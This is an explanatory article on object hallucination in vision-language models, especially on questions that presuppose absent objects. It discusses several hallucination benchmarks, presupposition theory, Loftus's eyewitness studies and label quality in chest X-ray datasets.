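# Hallucination under implicit reasoning in vision-language models, and its measurement with adversarial contextual prompts

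## Object hallucination and the yes-or-no test

A large vision-language model (LVLM) is a language model that also takes images and answers questions about them in text. These models sometimes describe things that are not in the image, an error called object hallucination. Whether a model makes this error can depend on how the question is worded. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (Seth, Manocha and Agarwal, 2024), which introduced the HALLUCINOGEN benchmark, gives an example from LLaVA-1.5, an open model released in 2023. Given an image with no person in it, the model correctly answers no when asked whether a person is present, but describes a position when asked where the person is.

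The question about presence is explicit, while the question about position is implicit because answering it correctly requires first checking that the person is there, even though the wording doesn't include that step. Most tests of object hallucination before HALLUCINOGEN used explicit questions or counted errors in captions.

### From image to answer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built the original LLaVA by joining an existing image model to an existing chat model. It shows the usual design in its simplest form. An image passes through three steps.

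1. A visual encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers (a vector) that represents what the patch contains. In LLaVA-1.5 there are 576 patches with 1,024 numbers each.
2. A small network, the connector, projects these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA this is a single matrix multiplication, H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the projected ones. Each projected vector is a visual token. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes these as extra prefix tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text.
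3. The language model generates the answer one token at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the image, the question and the tokens already generated.

The third step uses the same calculation to answer "no" to one question and "on the left" to another, with no separate stage that checks whether an object exists.

Errors can enter at each step. The encoder may miss a small object or represent a dog as something closer to a cat, leaving the language model with a bad description. The connector may blur details the encoder captured. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, tested for this by comparing each image's nearest neighbours before and after projection. In LLaVA and another open model, Idefics2, roughly half the neighbours changed, and both models' projected vectors did worse at retrieving matching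 bird photographs. They also trained a network to rebuild the encoder's output from the projected vectors, to show where in an image information is hard to recover. In one photograph where LLaVA misread a number, several of the patches containing the answer had high reconstruction loss. But these changes don't always do harm. Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 90% of its neighbour ranking in the projection, yet the share of bird searches with a correct first result rose from 4.23% to 10.65%.

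The usual suspected cause of hallucination at the generation step is a co-occurrence prior, the language model's learned expectation that objects often seen together are present together. A table, for example, raises the probability of "chair" whether or not the image has one. Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, give the common account, in which such expectations take over when the visual evidence is weak or ambiguous. This account may be too simple. Du, Zhan and Yang (2026), in *ROT*, compared the internal states behind hallucinated and correct words in LLaVA-1.5-7B captions. If the model were merely relying on the text, the states behind hallucinated words should resemble the textual context more closely than those behind correct words. Instead, they resembled both the textual and the visual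 context less.

The design does settle one thing about the missing person. In a model of this type, the encoder and the connector process the image without reference to the question, so both questions reach the language model with identical visual tokens. The difference between the two answers therefore has to arise in the third step. (Poor sight may still contribute. If the visual tokens are ambiguous, a small change of wording might be enough to tip the answer.)

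### What counts as an object hallucination

The term "object hallucination" predates LVLMs. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) used it for captions that name objects not in the scene. In this narrow sense, an object hallucination is a response that states or assumes that the image contains something it does not.

Object hallucination should be distinguished from three related errors. Suppose a photograph shows a red Volvo parked in front of a bus. Calling the car blue gets an attribute wrong, and placing it behind the bus gets a relation wrong, but the car exists in both cases. Saying that Volvo is a Norwegian company is a mistake about the world, which looking at the photograph would not correct. Papers define object hallucination differently. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen,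 Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats object, attribute and relation hallucination as separate types, under a general heading that also includes conflict with factual reality, while Du and colleagues include attributes and relations in object hallucination.

The distinction matters for implicit questions because an object hallucination can look like a relation error in the answer. If a model places an absent person "to the left of the bench", any location would be wrong because the person isn't in the image.

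### Counting objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues proposed the first widely used measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

To compute them, a program splits each caption into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to match them to the 80 object categories of MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. "Player" becomes "person", and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then compares the matched objects with those that human annotators outlined in the image or mentioned in their own captions. Both sources are needed because people often leave objects out of captions, and the outlined categories include "dining table" but not coffee tables.

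One of the paper's examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for an image without a bench. One of the caption's three objects is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs for the single caption is 1. CIDEr, a standard score for similarity to human captions, was 0.87 for this caption but only 0.54 for another model's correct caption, which didn't mention a bench. A captioning system could thus improve its published score while describing objects that aren't in the image. For the 2018 systems that the paper tested on its standard test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained a hallucinated object.

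To look for causes, the paper also compared the captioners' errors with the predictions of two simpler models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. In one example, the captioner followed "A plate of food with broccoli and a" with "fork". The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model's top prediction was "fork". Captioners that hallucinated more tended to make errors that matched the word model's predictions.

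CHAIR is less suited to LVLMs because their output varies greatly with the instruction. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked five models for "a short caption" of each image and then for "a brief description". The share of mPLUG-Owl's captions with a hallucinated object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%, and the captions became nearly three times as long. InstructBLIP, which wrote about eight words in either case, stayed below 4%. A model that writes less has fewer chances to mention an object that isn't there, so a low CHAIR score may reflect brevity as much as accuracy.

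### Polling with yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed to ask about one object at a time instead. Their method, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), puts the question "Is there a … in the image?" and accepts yes or no. The main version uses 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The difficulty lies in the choice of the absent objects, which POPE makes in three ways:

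- Random: any objects that the image lacks.
- Popular: the objects most frequent in the whole dataset that this image lacks.
- Adversarial: the objects that most often appear together with those in the image, but that this image lacks.

The popular and adversarial versions are based on an analysis of the models' captions. In four of the five models, about half of all hallucinated objects belonged to the ten most frequent MSCOCO categories. In images with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with one. The adversarial questions therefore directly test the co-occurrence prior.

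Accuracy fell as expected. InstructBLIP, the best of the five, scored 88.7% with random absent objects, 81.4% with popular ones and 74.4% with adversarial ones. To see where the points went, it helps to write accuracy out. If p is the share of items with the object present, then

accuracy = p × (share of present objects affirmed) + (1 − p) × (share of absent objects denied)

Suppose a model answers yes to all of 100 questions, 50 about present objects and 50 about absent ones. It gets every question about a present object right and every other question wrong, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 50%, without using the image at all. If 53 of the questions were about present objects, the same model would score 53%, and if only 10 were, it would score 10%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without p, the proportion of questions about present objects.

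MultiModal-GPT, one of the 2023 models, actually answered yes to every adversarial question. The table gives the adversarial results. The share of absent objects denied is calculated from the other two figures, using the formula with p = 0.5.

| Model (2023) | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects denied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 99.3% | 2.0% | 50.7% |
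| LLaVA | 99.9% | 1.7% | 50.8% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 83.3% | 49.9% | 66.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 93.3% | 55.4% | 74.4% |

Three of the five models showed little more than a yes-bias, the tendency to say an object is present whatever the image shows. InstructBLIP, by contrast, affirmed 93% to 94% of present objects in all three versions, while by the same calculation the share of absent objects it correctly denied fell from 83.5% (random) to 68.8% (popular) and 55.4% (adversarial). Its accuracy fell only because it more often affirmed absent objects that would have been plausible in the scene.

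Yes-bias also undermines one argument for POPE, that its results are stable across different wordings of the question. Li and colleagues inferred this after trying four wordings on LLaVA, whose F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 66.7 and 68.7. But LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time, and a model that always answers yes to a balanced set has an F1 of 66.7. The scores were probably stable mostly because LLaVA almost always answered yes.

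Two other benchmarks from 2023 widened the range of questions. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines open descriptions of 1,004 images with yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations. Its existence questions name absent objects that annotators thought a model would be likely to hallucinate. LLaVA correctly answered no to 4.4% of these questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4V to 89.6%. *HALLUSIONBENCH* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images, many of them charts, maps and optical illusions. More than half the images are edited versions in which the correct answer may change. One score gives credit for a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image, so always answering yes fails wherever the answers differ. GPT-4V earned credit for 31.42% of questions. The benchmark also measures yes-bias as the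 share of yes answers among a model's errors, where a value near one half indicates no bias toward yes or no.

CHAIR and POPE remain the standard measures of object hallucination. Two 2026 papers, one by Alvi and colleagues and one by Du and colleagues, report both, mostly for small open models. LLaVA-1.5-7B is still a common baseline, and in Alvi and colleagues' tests, 53% of its unmodified captions contained a hallucinated object.

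### What an explicit question leaves out

Seth and colleagues object that POPE, AMBER and HallusionBench all rely on simple questions that ask the model to identify an object. The objection is fair for POPE and for AMBER's existence questions, whose wording specifies what the model should check. It is too broad for HallusionBench, which includes charts and illusions.

Li and colleagues checked whether a model's yes-or-no answers agree with its captions. They took the objects to which a model had answered no and searched for them in the captions it wrote. None of the 1,303 such objects for InstructBLIP appeared, and only five of the 1,445 for MiniGPT-4 did. This is good evidence that the answers to explicit questions are not arbitrary. In a caption, though, the model chooses which objects to name and can leave out one for which it has little evidence. A question about where the person is standing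 removes that option because it presupposes that a person is there. The model can reject the premise only if it checks for the person without being told to, and a perfect POPE score is no evidence that it will.

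## Questions that take an object's presence for granted

To answer a question such as "Where is the person?" correctly, a model must check whether the image contains a person, even though the question doesn't ask for this check. Seth and colleagues (2025) call this check implicit reasoning in *HALLUCINOGEN*, the published version of the paper that introduced the benchmark.

In most research on language models, "implicit reasoning" means reasoning that a model carries out in its hidden states (the vectors it computes between input and output) without writing down any steps. For example, a model may be reasoning implicitly in this sense if it is asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower and replies "Paris" without first writing "France". Here "implicit" describes the computation, while Seth and colleagues use it to describe what the question leaves out. The two senses are independent,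 since a model could write out the step that the question left implicit, such as "First I'll check whether there is a person". Failure on implicit questions is therefore not by itself evidence that a model reasons badly in its hidden states.

### Presupposition and the negation test

Linguists call the assumption that makes the check necessary a presupposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), this is information that speakers mark as taken for granted rather than present as their main point. Many ordinary expressions carry presuppositions. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them, and a definite description such as "the chair" presupposes that there is a chair.

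The standard test for a presupposition is to negate the sentence and check what it still implies. "The chair is red" and "The chair is not red" contradict each other, but both imply that there is a chair. An ordinary implication, such as that the chair has a warm colour, follows from "The chair is red" but not from "The chair is not red". Presuppositions usually remain in questions too, so "Is the chair red?" still presupposes that there is a chair.

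Negation alone can mislead as a test for presupposition, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying several constructions. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't. A speaker can also cancel a presupposition by denying it, as a model does when it rejects a false premise. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone asked whether it was the knave who stole the tarts replies, "Certainly not: there is no knave here."

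Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when a presupposition is false. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that "The King of France is bald" is false because it claims, in part, that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that such a sentence can be neither true nor false. In the 1970s Robert Stalnaker shifted attention from sentences to the people using them. On his account, a presupposition is something a speaker would normally expect to find in the common ground. *Notes on Presupposition* (Gawron, 2021), following another linguist, defines the common ground as the propositions that the participants mutually assume to be taken for granted.

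Stalnaker's account allows listeners to update the common ground when a speaker presupposes something that isn't yet in it. If someone says "I have to pick up my sister from the airport", the listener usually adds the sister to the common ground rather than objecting that nobody had mentioned her. David Lewis named this adjustment "accommodation" in 1979, and the most serious objection to treating a model's answer as an error comes from it.

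### Five requests about a missing chair

Requests that mention a chair differ in how strongly they imply that it is present. The table shows the results of the test for five such requests, assuming the image contains no chair.

| Request | Does it presuppose a chair? | A correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a chair?" | No | "No." |
| "Where is the chair?" | Yes | "There is no chair in the image." |
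| "What colour is the chair?" | Yes | "There is no chair in the image." |
| "What if we removed the chair?" | Yes | "There is no chair to remove." |
| "Look for signs of a chair." | No, but it suggests there may be one | "I see no signs of a chair." |

A question can't be negated quite as a statement can, so it helps to test its possible answers. "The chair is by the window" and "The chair is not by the window" both assume that there is a chair, as do "The chair is green" and "The chair is not green". The explicit question can be answered "There is a chair" or "There is no chair", and the second answer doesn't assume that there is one.

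The removal question also assumes that a chair is present, though less obviously, because "what if" introduces a hypothetical. Only the removal is hypothetical, since there has to be a chair to remove. This question is also harder to grade than the others. The reply "Nothing would change" is true of an image without a chair, but it could come from a model that detected the absence or from one that treated the chair as present but unimportant. A reply that mentions the absence removes this ambiguity.

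The prompt "Look for signs of a chair" leaves open whether there is a chair, because it uses "a chair" instead of "the chair" and someone can look for signs of a thing that turns out not to exist. It may still raise the expectation of finding one, since people seldom ask for a search without a reason. A model that invents signs of a chair has followed a suggestion rather than, strictly, accepted a false premise. The correct reply is simply that there are no signs of one. Seth and colleagues use both prompts that presuppose an object and prompts that only suggest one, so an error on their benchmark isn't necessarily a failure to reject a presupposition.

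### Loftus's experiments with eyewitnesses

People are also sensitive to these differences. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an earlier study in which 100 students watched a short film of a car accident. Half then answered questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?", and half answered the same questions with "the" in place of "a". The students who read "the" were more likely to report seeing the item, whether or not it was in the film.

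In the 1975 paper, Loftus tested whether a presupposition also affects what people report later, using four experiments with a total of 490 participants. In the first, 150 students watched a film in which a car failed to stop at a stop sign and caused a collision. Loftus asked half of them how fast the car was going "when it ran the stop sign" and the other half how fast it was going "when it turned right". A few minutes later, 53% of the first group said they had seen a stop sign, compared with 35% of the second. The film did show a stop sign, so the question might only have strengthened a true memory.

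In the other experiments, the earlier questions contained false presuppositions, and students answered the final questions a week later. In one, 40 students watched eight demonstrators disrupt a class. Those asked about "the twelve demonstrators" later recalled an average of 8.85, while those asked about "the four demonstrators" recalled 6.40. In another, 150 students watched a car accident, and half of them answered a question about the speed of a white sports car "when it passed the barn", although there was no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen one, compared with 2.7% of those whose question had not mentioned a barn.

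Loftus's fourth experiment tested whether mentioning an object, such as the barn, was enough to plant the idea of it. Of the experiments, it is the closest to the contrast between explicit and implicit questions. Three groups of 50 people watched a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered 40 filler questions mixed with five direct questions about things that weren't in the film ("Did you see a school bus in the film?"). Another answered the same fillers mixed with five questions that presupposed those things ("Did you see the children getting on the school bus?"). The control group answered only the fillers. A week later, everyone answered the five direct questions.

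| Absent item | Control | Earlier direct question | Earlier false presupposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 6% | 12% | 26% |
| Truck at the beginning | 0% | 8% | 22% |
| Centre line on the road | 8% | 14% | 26% |
| Woman pushing the carriage | 26% | 36% | 54% |
| Barn | 2% | 8% | 18% |
| Average | 8.4% | 15.6% | 29.2% |

The false presuppositions raised the share of "yes" answers significantly above that of both other groups. The direct-question and control groups did not differ significantly. A man was pushing the carriage, but a quarter of the control group reported a woman without prompting, perhaps because they expected one, and the presupposition roughly doubled that share. This looks like the combination that LVLMs handle poorly, in which an absent object is plausible in the scene and the question assumes it is there.

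Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PVFH-Bench*, draw the comparison with models directly. For each of 258 photographs they chose an absent object that resembles something in the image, such as a magazine where there is only a newspaper. They asked whether the object was in the image, and separately asked about its position. Averaged over ten models, five of which also ran in a reasoning mode, accuracy was 77.78% on the direct question and 43.51% on the question that presupposed the object. The image and the object were the same, so the form of the question made the difference. (The two scores aren't on quite the same scale, since a model that always says "no" would get every one of these direct questions right.)

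In both people and models, presupposing an absent object produces more false reports of it than asking whether it is present. Otherwise, the comparison is weaker. Loftus's four experiments measured answers to a later question, and she attributed those answers to changes in memory. Tests of LVLMs usually score the immediate reply to the leading question, as the earlier headlight study did. To match the four experiments, a test would first ask a model about the chair's colour and then, later in the same conversation, ask whether there is a chair.

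Loftus's witnesses also had to rely on memory, while a model has the image available as it answers. According to research summarised by Dodd, a psychologist discussing Loftus's results, a listener who can't confirm a presupposition from independent evidence will probably treat it as fact. A witness asked about a barn a few minutes after a brief film can't check whether there was one, but a model asked about a chair in a clear photograph can, so the witness's excuse doesn't apply to the model.

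### How benchmarks classify false premises

Researchers tested models with false premises before HALLUCINOGEN. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (Guo, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) describes an early benchmark, NOPE (Negative Object Presence Evaluation), as a set of questions about absent objects, where the model has to acknowledge the missing evidence instead of supplying a plausible answer. The paper contrasts NOPE with POPE, which uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

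*How Easy is It to Fool Your Multimodal LLMs?* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) widened the range of questions with MAD-Bench. Its 1,000 questions fall into five categories: absent objects (778 questions), misdescribed scenes (115), misread text (51), wrong counts (32) and wrong attributes (24). Only the absent-object questions test object hallucination in the narrow sense, but they make up most of the overall score. The smaller categories support only rough conclusions, since a single attribute question changes that category's score by about four percentage points.

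Qian and colleagues give an example similar to the missing person, in which LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered that an image contained no cat, then described the cat when asked its colour. They found that models of the time coped fairly well with questions beginning "Is", "Are" or "Can", so they prompted GPT-4o to write questions that favour openings such as "What" and "How". They tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024, and accuracy ranged from 3.85% for Ferret to 82.82% for GPT-4V. Ferret and Kosmos-2, which also scored low, can mark objects with boxes. Qian and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that these models had learned from examples where the named object was always present, and so tried to locate whatever the question mentioned.

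HaloQuest, also from 2024, combined false premises with images that are hard to interpret. In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that it has about 7,800 questions and covers three types of problem, compared with one in NOPE.

The most detailed division comes from Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*. Their benchmark, JBA, sorts false premises into three levels and thirteen subtypes, according to the ability a model needs to recognise them:

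- Perceptual: entity existence, visual attributes, numerical attributes, state attributes, textual content and symbolic meaning.
- Cognitive: spatial relations, interaction relations, part–whole relations, emotional state and scene.
- Reasoning: logical relations and commonsense knowledge.

An absent chair belongs under entity existence. A chair that is present but on the other side of the table belongs under spatial relations.

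To make a question, one model finds something true in a photograph, such as the meaning of a symbol, and writes a short caption around it. A second model replaces the true detail with a false one and writes a question that states the false detail while asking about something else. Skipping the replacement produces questions with true premises, which prevent a model that rejects every premise from getting a perfect score.

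All four of the existing models that Li and colleagues tested scored highest at the reasoning level, although the names of the levels suggest that it should be the hardest. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of them overall, scored 77.7% on perceptual premises, 71.2% on cognitive ones and 84.3% on reasoning ones. This may be because a premise that conflicts with common sense looks odd even without the image, whereas a question about an absent chair looks ordinary.

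These scores need some interpretation. Li and colleagues call the main one False Premise Coverage, but the formula they print would give 100% to any model that labelled every question as having a true or a false premise. Their published figures do fit together if the score is ordinary accuracy on a set with equal numbers of true and false premises. In that case

accuracy = f × (share of "false premise" labels that are right) + (1 − f) × (share of "true premise" labels that are right)

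where f is the share of questions that the model labels as having a false premise. The paper gives everything except f. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B the equation is 75.9 = f × 84.0 + (1 − f) × 70.9, so f is about 0.38. Of all the questions, 0.38 × 84.0%, or about 32%, had false premises that the model recognised. Since half the questions had false premises, it recognised about 64% of them. The table repeats the calculation for the other models.

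| Model | Published score | False premises recognised | True premises wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 75.9% | 64% | 12% |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 72.0% | 54% | 10% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 65.9% | 50% | 19% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (2024) | 62.4% | 32% | 7% |

On this reading, LLaVA-OneVision scored worst because it rejected so few premises, whether true or false. The older LLaVA-1.5 rejected more of the false premises, but also nearly a fifth of the true ones. A test with only false premises cannot detect this second error, called over-rejection.

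### When the question survives its false premise

A JBA question may still have an answer, because it states a false premise about one thing while asking about another. An example is "Next to the chair, what colour is the table?", asked about an image with a table but no chair. A reply that pointed out the missing chair and gave the table's colour would be more helpful than one that only pointed out the missing chair.

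*Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, a paper on the philosophy of language, describes the same possibility and uses its title as the name for cases where a sentence's false presuppositions don't stop it doing its main job. A question's main job is to ask for information, so a simple test is to delete the false part and see whether a question remains. Deleting the chair from the example leaves "What colour is the table?", whereas deleting it from "Where is the chair?" leaves nothing to answer.

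Zhu and colleagues built this distinction into MMOOC, a benchmark with more than 41,000 pairs of images and questions. The question "What is the dog holding?" has a visual false premise if the image contains no dog, and the model should decline to answer. The question "Based on this painting by Picasso from 1920, what object is in the center?" has a misleading premise if the image is a photograph. The model should still name the object, because the photograph has something in its centre.

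The table gives results for open-ended questions. Each score is the average of how often the model did the right thing and how highly three other language models rated its reasoning.

| Model | Visual false premise (should decline) | Misleading premise (should answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 86.00 | 83.25 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.50 | 74.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.00 | 21.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.50 | 61.50 |
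| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 5.75 | 28.00 |

A model can do well on both kinds of question, as Qwen3-VL-8B did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro usually answered where it should have declined. Claude's low scores are harder to interpret because it scored 88.25 on yes-or-no questions with a misleading premise, among the highest of the 18 models. Its 21.75 on open-ended questions may partly reflect how it phrased its replies or how the judges read them.

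MMOOC's standard reply to a visual false premise is "I can't answer", which is weaker than rejecting the premise. Someone who asks what the dog is holding learns more from "There is no dog". The ratings of a model's reasoning partly make up for this because they reward explaining what is missing.

### Why answering as asked is a failure

MMOOC shows that a false premise doesn't always make answering wrong. For a question such as "Where is the chair?", however, the case against answering as asked can be set out in steps:

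1. The question presupposes that the image contains a chair.
2. The image does not contain a chair.
3. A reply that gives a position, such as "by the window", is true only if there is a chair in that position.
4. Therefore no reply that gives a position is true.
5. The person asking wants to know what the image shows, and "There is no chair" is a true reply that would tell them.
6. A model that gives an untrue reply when a true and useful one is available has failed.

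The third step doesn't depend on whether Russell or Strawson is right. If there is no chair, Russell would call "The chair is by the window" false and Strawson would call it neither true nor false, so neither would call it true. The error is particularly harmful because of the first step, in which the questioner already believes there is a chair. An answer that confidently states where the chair is confirms that belief and gives them no reason to question it.

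The fifth step is the most open to dispute because it assumes something about what the questioner wants. One objection is based on accommodation, since a cooperative listener doesn't challenge every unfamiliar assumption. Lauri Karttunen, one of the first linguists to describe the practice, wrote that a listener is "entitled and expected" to extend the context as required (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who asks about the chair may know the room, and the chair may be half hidden. A helpful listener would then trust them and give the chair's most likely position. According to this objection, if people would think it rude to dispute the sister at the airport, a model shouldn't dispute the chair either.

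It is reasonable to accept a speaker's word that she has a sister, because she knows and the listener usually doesn't. With a photograph, both parties can see the same evidence, and it contradicts the assumption. According to the encyclopedia, accommodation generally works only when the new information is uncontentious, and assuming a chair that plainly isn't in the picture doesn't meet that condition.

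The objection also doesn't account for the position the model reports. Accommodation would allow the model to take the chair's existence for granted, but "by the window" is a new claim, which the questioner never made and the image doesn't support. By comparison, the listener at the airport accepts that there is a sister but doesn't go on to describe the sister's clothes.

The objection is reasonable where the image or the wording is unclear. If the photograph shows a stool and someone asks about "the chair", they probably mean the stool, and "The stool is by the window" is a better reply than a flat denial. The same applies to Wang and colleagues' example, where the question mentions a magazine but the image shows a newspaper. They accept any reply that avoids the false premise, but they mark a model wrong if it gives the newspaper's position while calling it a magazine, even though it may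 have correctly identified the object the person meant. Some of the errors they count could therefore be charitable readings of the question that use the wrong name. A model can avoid the problem by correcting the name as it answers: "I don't see a magazine, but there is a newspaper on the table."

The questioner's purpose can also change what counts as a good answer. Someone planning a room might ask "Where is the chair?" about a sketch because they want a suggestion. The fifth step then fails, and the task is to invent a position. If an object could be hidden or too small to make out, "I can't see a chair" is more accurate than "There is no chair". In both cases, the model must still determine whether the image shows a chair to give the right reply.

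## Salient and latent entities

Seth and colleagues distinguish between salient and latent entities in HALLUCINOGEN. Salient entities are "prominent, visibly recognizable objects such as a car". Latent entities "are not readily visible and require domain knowledge or contextual reasoning for accurate inference", and the main example is a disease such as pneumonia. Half of HALLUCINOGEN concerns diseases in chest X-rays, and checking that a disease is present is much harder than recognising a chair or a barn.

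### Two properties in one definition

A latent entity, by definition, is both hard to see and hard to recognise without knowledge or reasoning beyond ordinary looking. Pointing at an entity helps to separate these two properties. If someone points at a tiny clock on a distant tower, anyone can then see that it is a clock, so the only difficulty was finding it. If a radiologist points at a pale patch on an X-ray, most people will see the patch but still not know what it means.

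| Entity | Hard to see? | Needs expertise? |
|---|---|---|
| A car in the foreground | No | No |
| A small, distant clock | Yes | No |
| A camouflaged animal | Yes | Little or none, once someone points it out |
| A fracture obvious to any radiologist | No, for a trained eye | Yes |
| Pneumonia | Often | Yes |

The car is salient and pneumonia is latent, but the three entities between them don't clearly fit either definition. HALLUCINOGEN classifies entities by dataset, so these cases don't have to be resolved. Its 3,000 image-object pairs from MSCOCO count as salient, and its 3,000 pairs of X-rays and diseases count as latent. A clock a few pixels wide would therefore count as salient, and a clock is one of Seth and colleagues' examples. Comparing the two halves also means comparing photographs with X-rays and everyday words with medical ones.

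The latent entities vary in how directly an X-ray shows them. They include cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, which a radiologist can judge from the heart's outline, and pneumonia, an infection that the X-ray shows only through its effects.

### Checking for a car and checking for a disease

An absent object has no visibility of its own, so what matters is how easily a model would see the object if it were there. Suppose an entity is present in half of all images. A model notices it in a share d of the images that contain it, and never reports it falsely. When the model notices nothing, the probability that the entity is there anyway is

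(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d)

Suppose a car and pneumonia each have a 50% chance of being present before the model examines the image. If the model notices 95% of cars and finds none, the chance that a car is present falls to about 5%, and "There is no car" is a safe reply. If it notices only 20% of pneumonias and finds none, the chance of pneumonia is still 44%, so the model has almost no grounds for saying that there is none.

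Different diseases can share the same signs, so finding a sign on an image doesn't settle the diagnosis. Consolidation, for example, is an area of lung whose air spaces have been filled, so that it looks white and hides the blood vessels behind it. *Practical Imaging Interpretation in Patients Suspected of Having Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a set of recommendations for radiologists, illustrates it with a patient who has infectious pneumonia but also lists cancer as a possible cause. To get from the image to "pneumonia", a reader has to notice the white area, recognise it as consolidation and then choose between causes. A model can get the first step right and still go wrong at the later ones. *Med-StepBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical models, includes errors in which a model mistakes normal anatomy or an imaging artefact for a lesion.

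Sometimes the question can't be answered from the image alone. *CheXpert* (2019), which introduced another large X-ray collection, included pneumonia as a label "despite being a clinical diagnosis", meaning that doctors also rely on evidence from outside the image. According to *Will the computer see you now ?*, a HackerNoon article on automated pneumonia diagnosis, a patient with a weakened immune system can have pneumonia and a normal X-ray. An X-ray is therefore only part of the evidence for pneumonia, whereas a photograph is usually enough to tell whether it shows a car.

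### Where the NIH labels come from

The correct answers for HALLUCINOGEN's latent entities come from the NIH Chest X-ray dataset, which has 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. It covers fourteen findings: atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), cardiomegaly, effusion, infiltration, mass, nodule, pneumonia, pneumothorax, consolidation, edema, emphysema, fibrosis, pleural thickening and hernia.

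Radiologists didn't go through the images to assign these labels. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, which introduced an earlier version with eight findings, extracted them from the written reports that accompanied the images:

1. Two programs search the findings and conclusions of each report for disease names, and match different names for the same disease to one entry in a medical vocabulary.
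2. Hand-written grammatical rules discard negated mentions ("clear of pneumothorax") and uncertain ones ("suggesting obstructive lung disease").
3. The remaining diseases become the image's labels. If the report mentions no disease, the image counts as normal.

Seth and colleagues cite an estimated accuracy of more than 90%. The test in *ChestX-ray8* gives a similar figure, but it measures agreement with reports. Wang, Peng and colleagues ran their method on 2,435 reports from another collection, which human annotators had already labelled. Overall, 90% of the labels it assigned were correct. The figure was 74% for infiltration and 66% for pneumonia, though only 40 of the reports had pneumonia as a finding.

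Human readers agree fairly well about what the reports mean. In *TieNet* (2018), two radiologists independently labelled 900 NIH reports and reached a kappa of 84.3%, where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. But a model is given the X-ray, not the report. The person who wrote the report may also have had earlier images and the reason for the examination, since reports usually have sections for both.

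In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Luke Oakden-Rayner of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning examined the images to judge how accurate their labels were. He found labelling problems in the NIH dataset and one other, some of them significant, according to Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*. He warned that a disconnect between how a dataset is developed and how it is used can affect the accuracy, meaning and clinical relevance of the labels.

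The 74% and 66% from *ChestX-ray8* are for findings that the labels mark as present. A test of hallucination depends even more on findings marked as absent, because a wrong "absent" label makes a correct answer look like a hallucination. The rule that discards uncertain mentions makes wrong "absent" labels likely. If a report says "possible pneumonia", the image gets no pneumonia label, and the benchmark treats the disease as absent.

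Other X-ray collections have similar problems. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert with the judgements of two radiologists. Pneumonia was among the labels the radiologists disputed most, and they usually replaced it with no finding, effusion or atelectasis. The paper attributes a substantial part of the disagreement to real differences between readers.

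Seth and colleagues apply three filters to reduce errors:

- They use only the NIH test set, which they describe as having exact bounding boxes (rectangles drawn around a finding) and confidence scores for each pair of image and disease.
- They remove images with no label or with "no finding".
- They keep only images with fewer than three disease labels, because heavily labelled images tend to contain more mistakes.

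The description of the boxes doesn't match the dataset's paper. A radiologist drew boxes for 200 instances of each of eight findings, or 1,600 in total, across 983 images. At least 1,400 of HALLUCINOGEN's 3,000 pairs therefore can't have a box. Boxes also only help confirm that a disease is present, since an absent disease leaves nothing to draw around.

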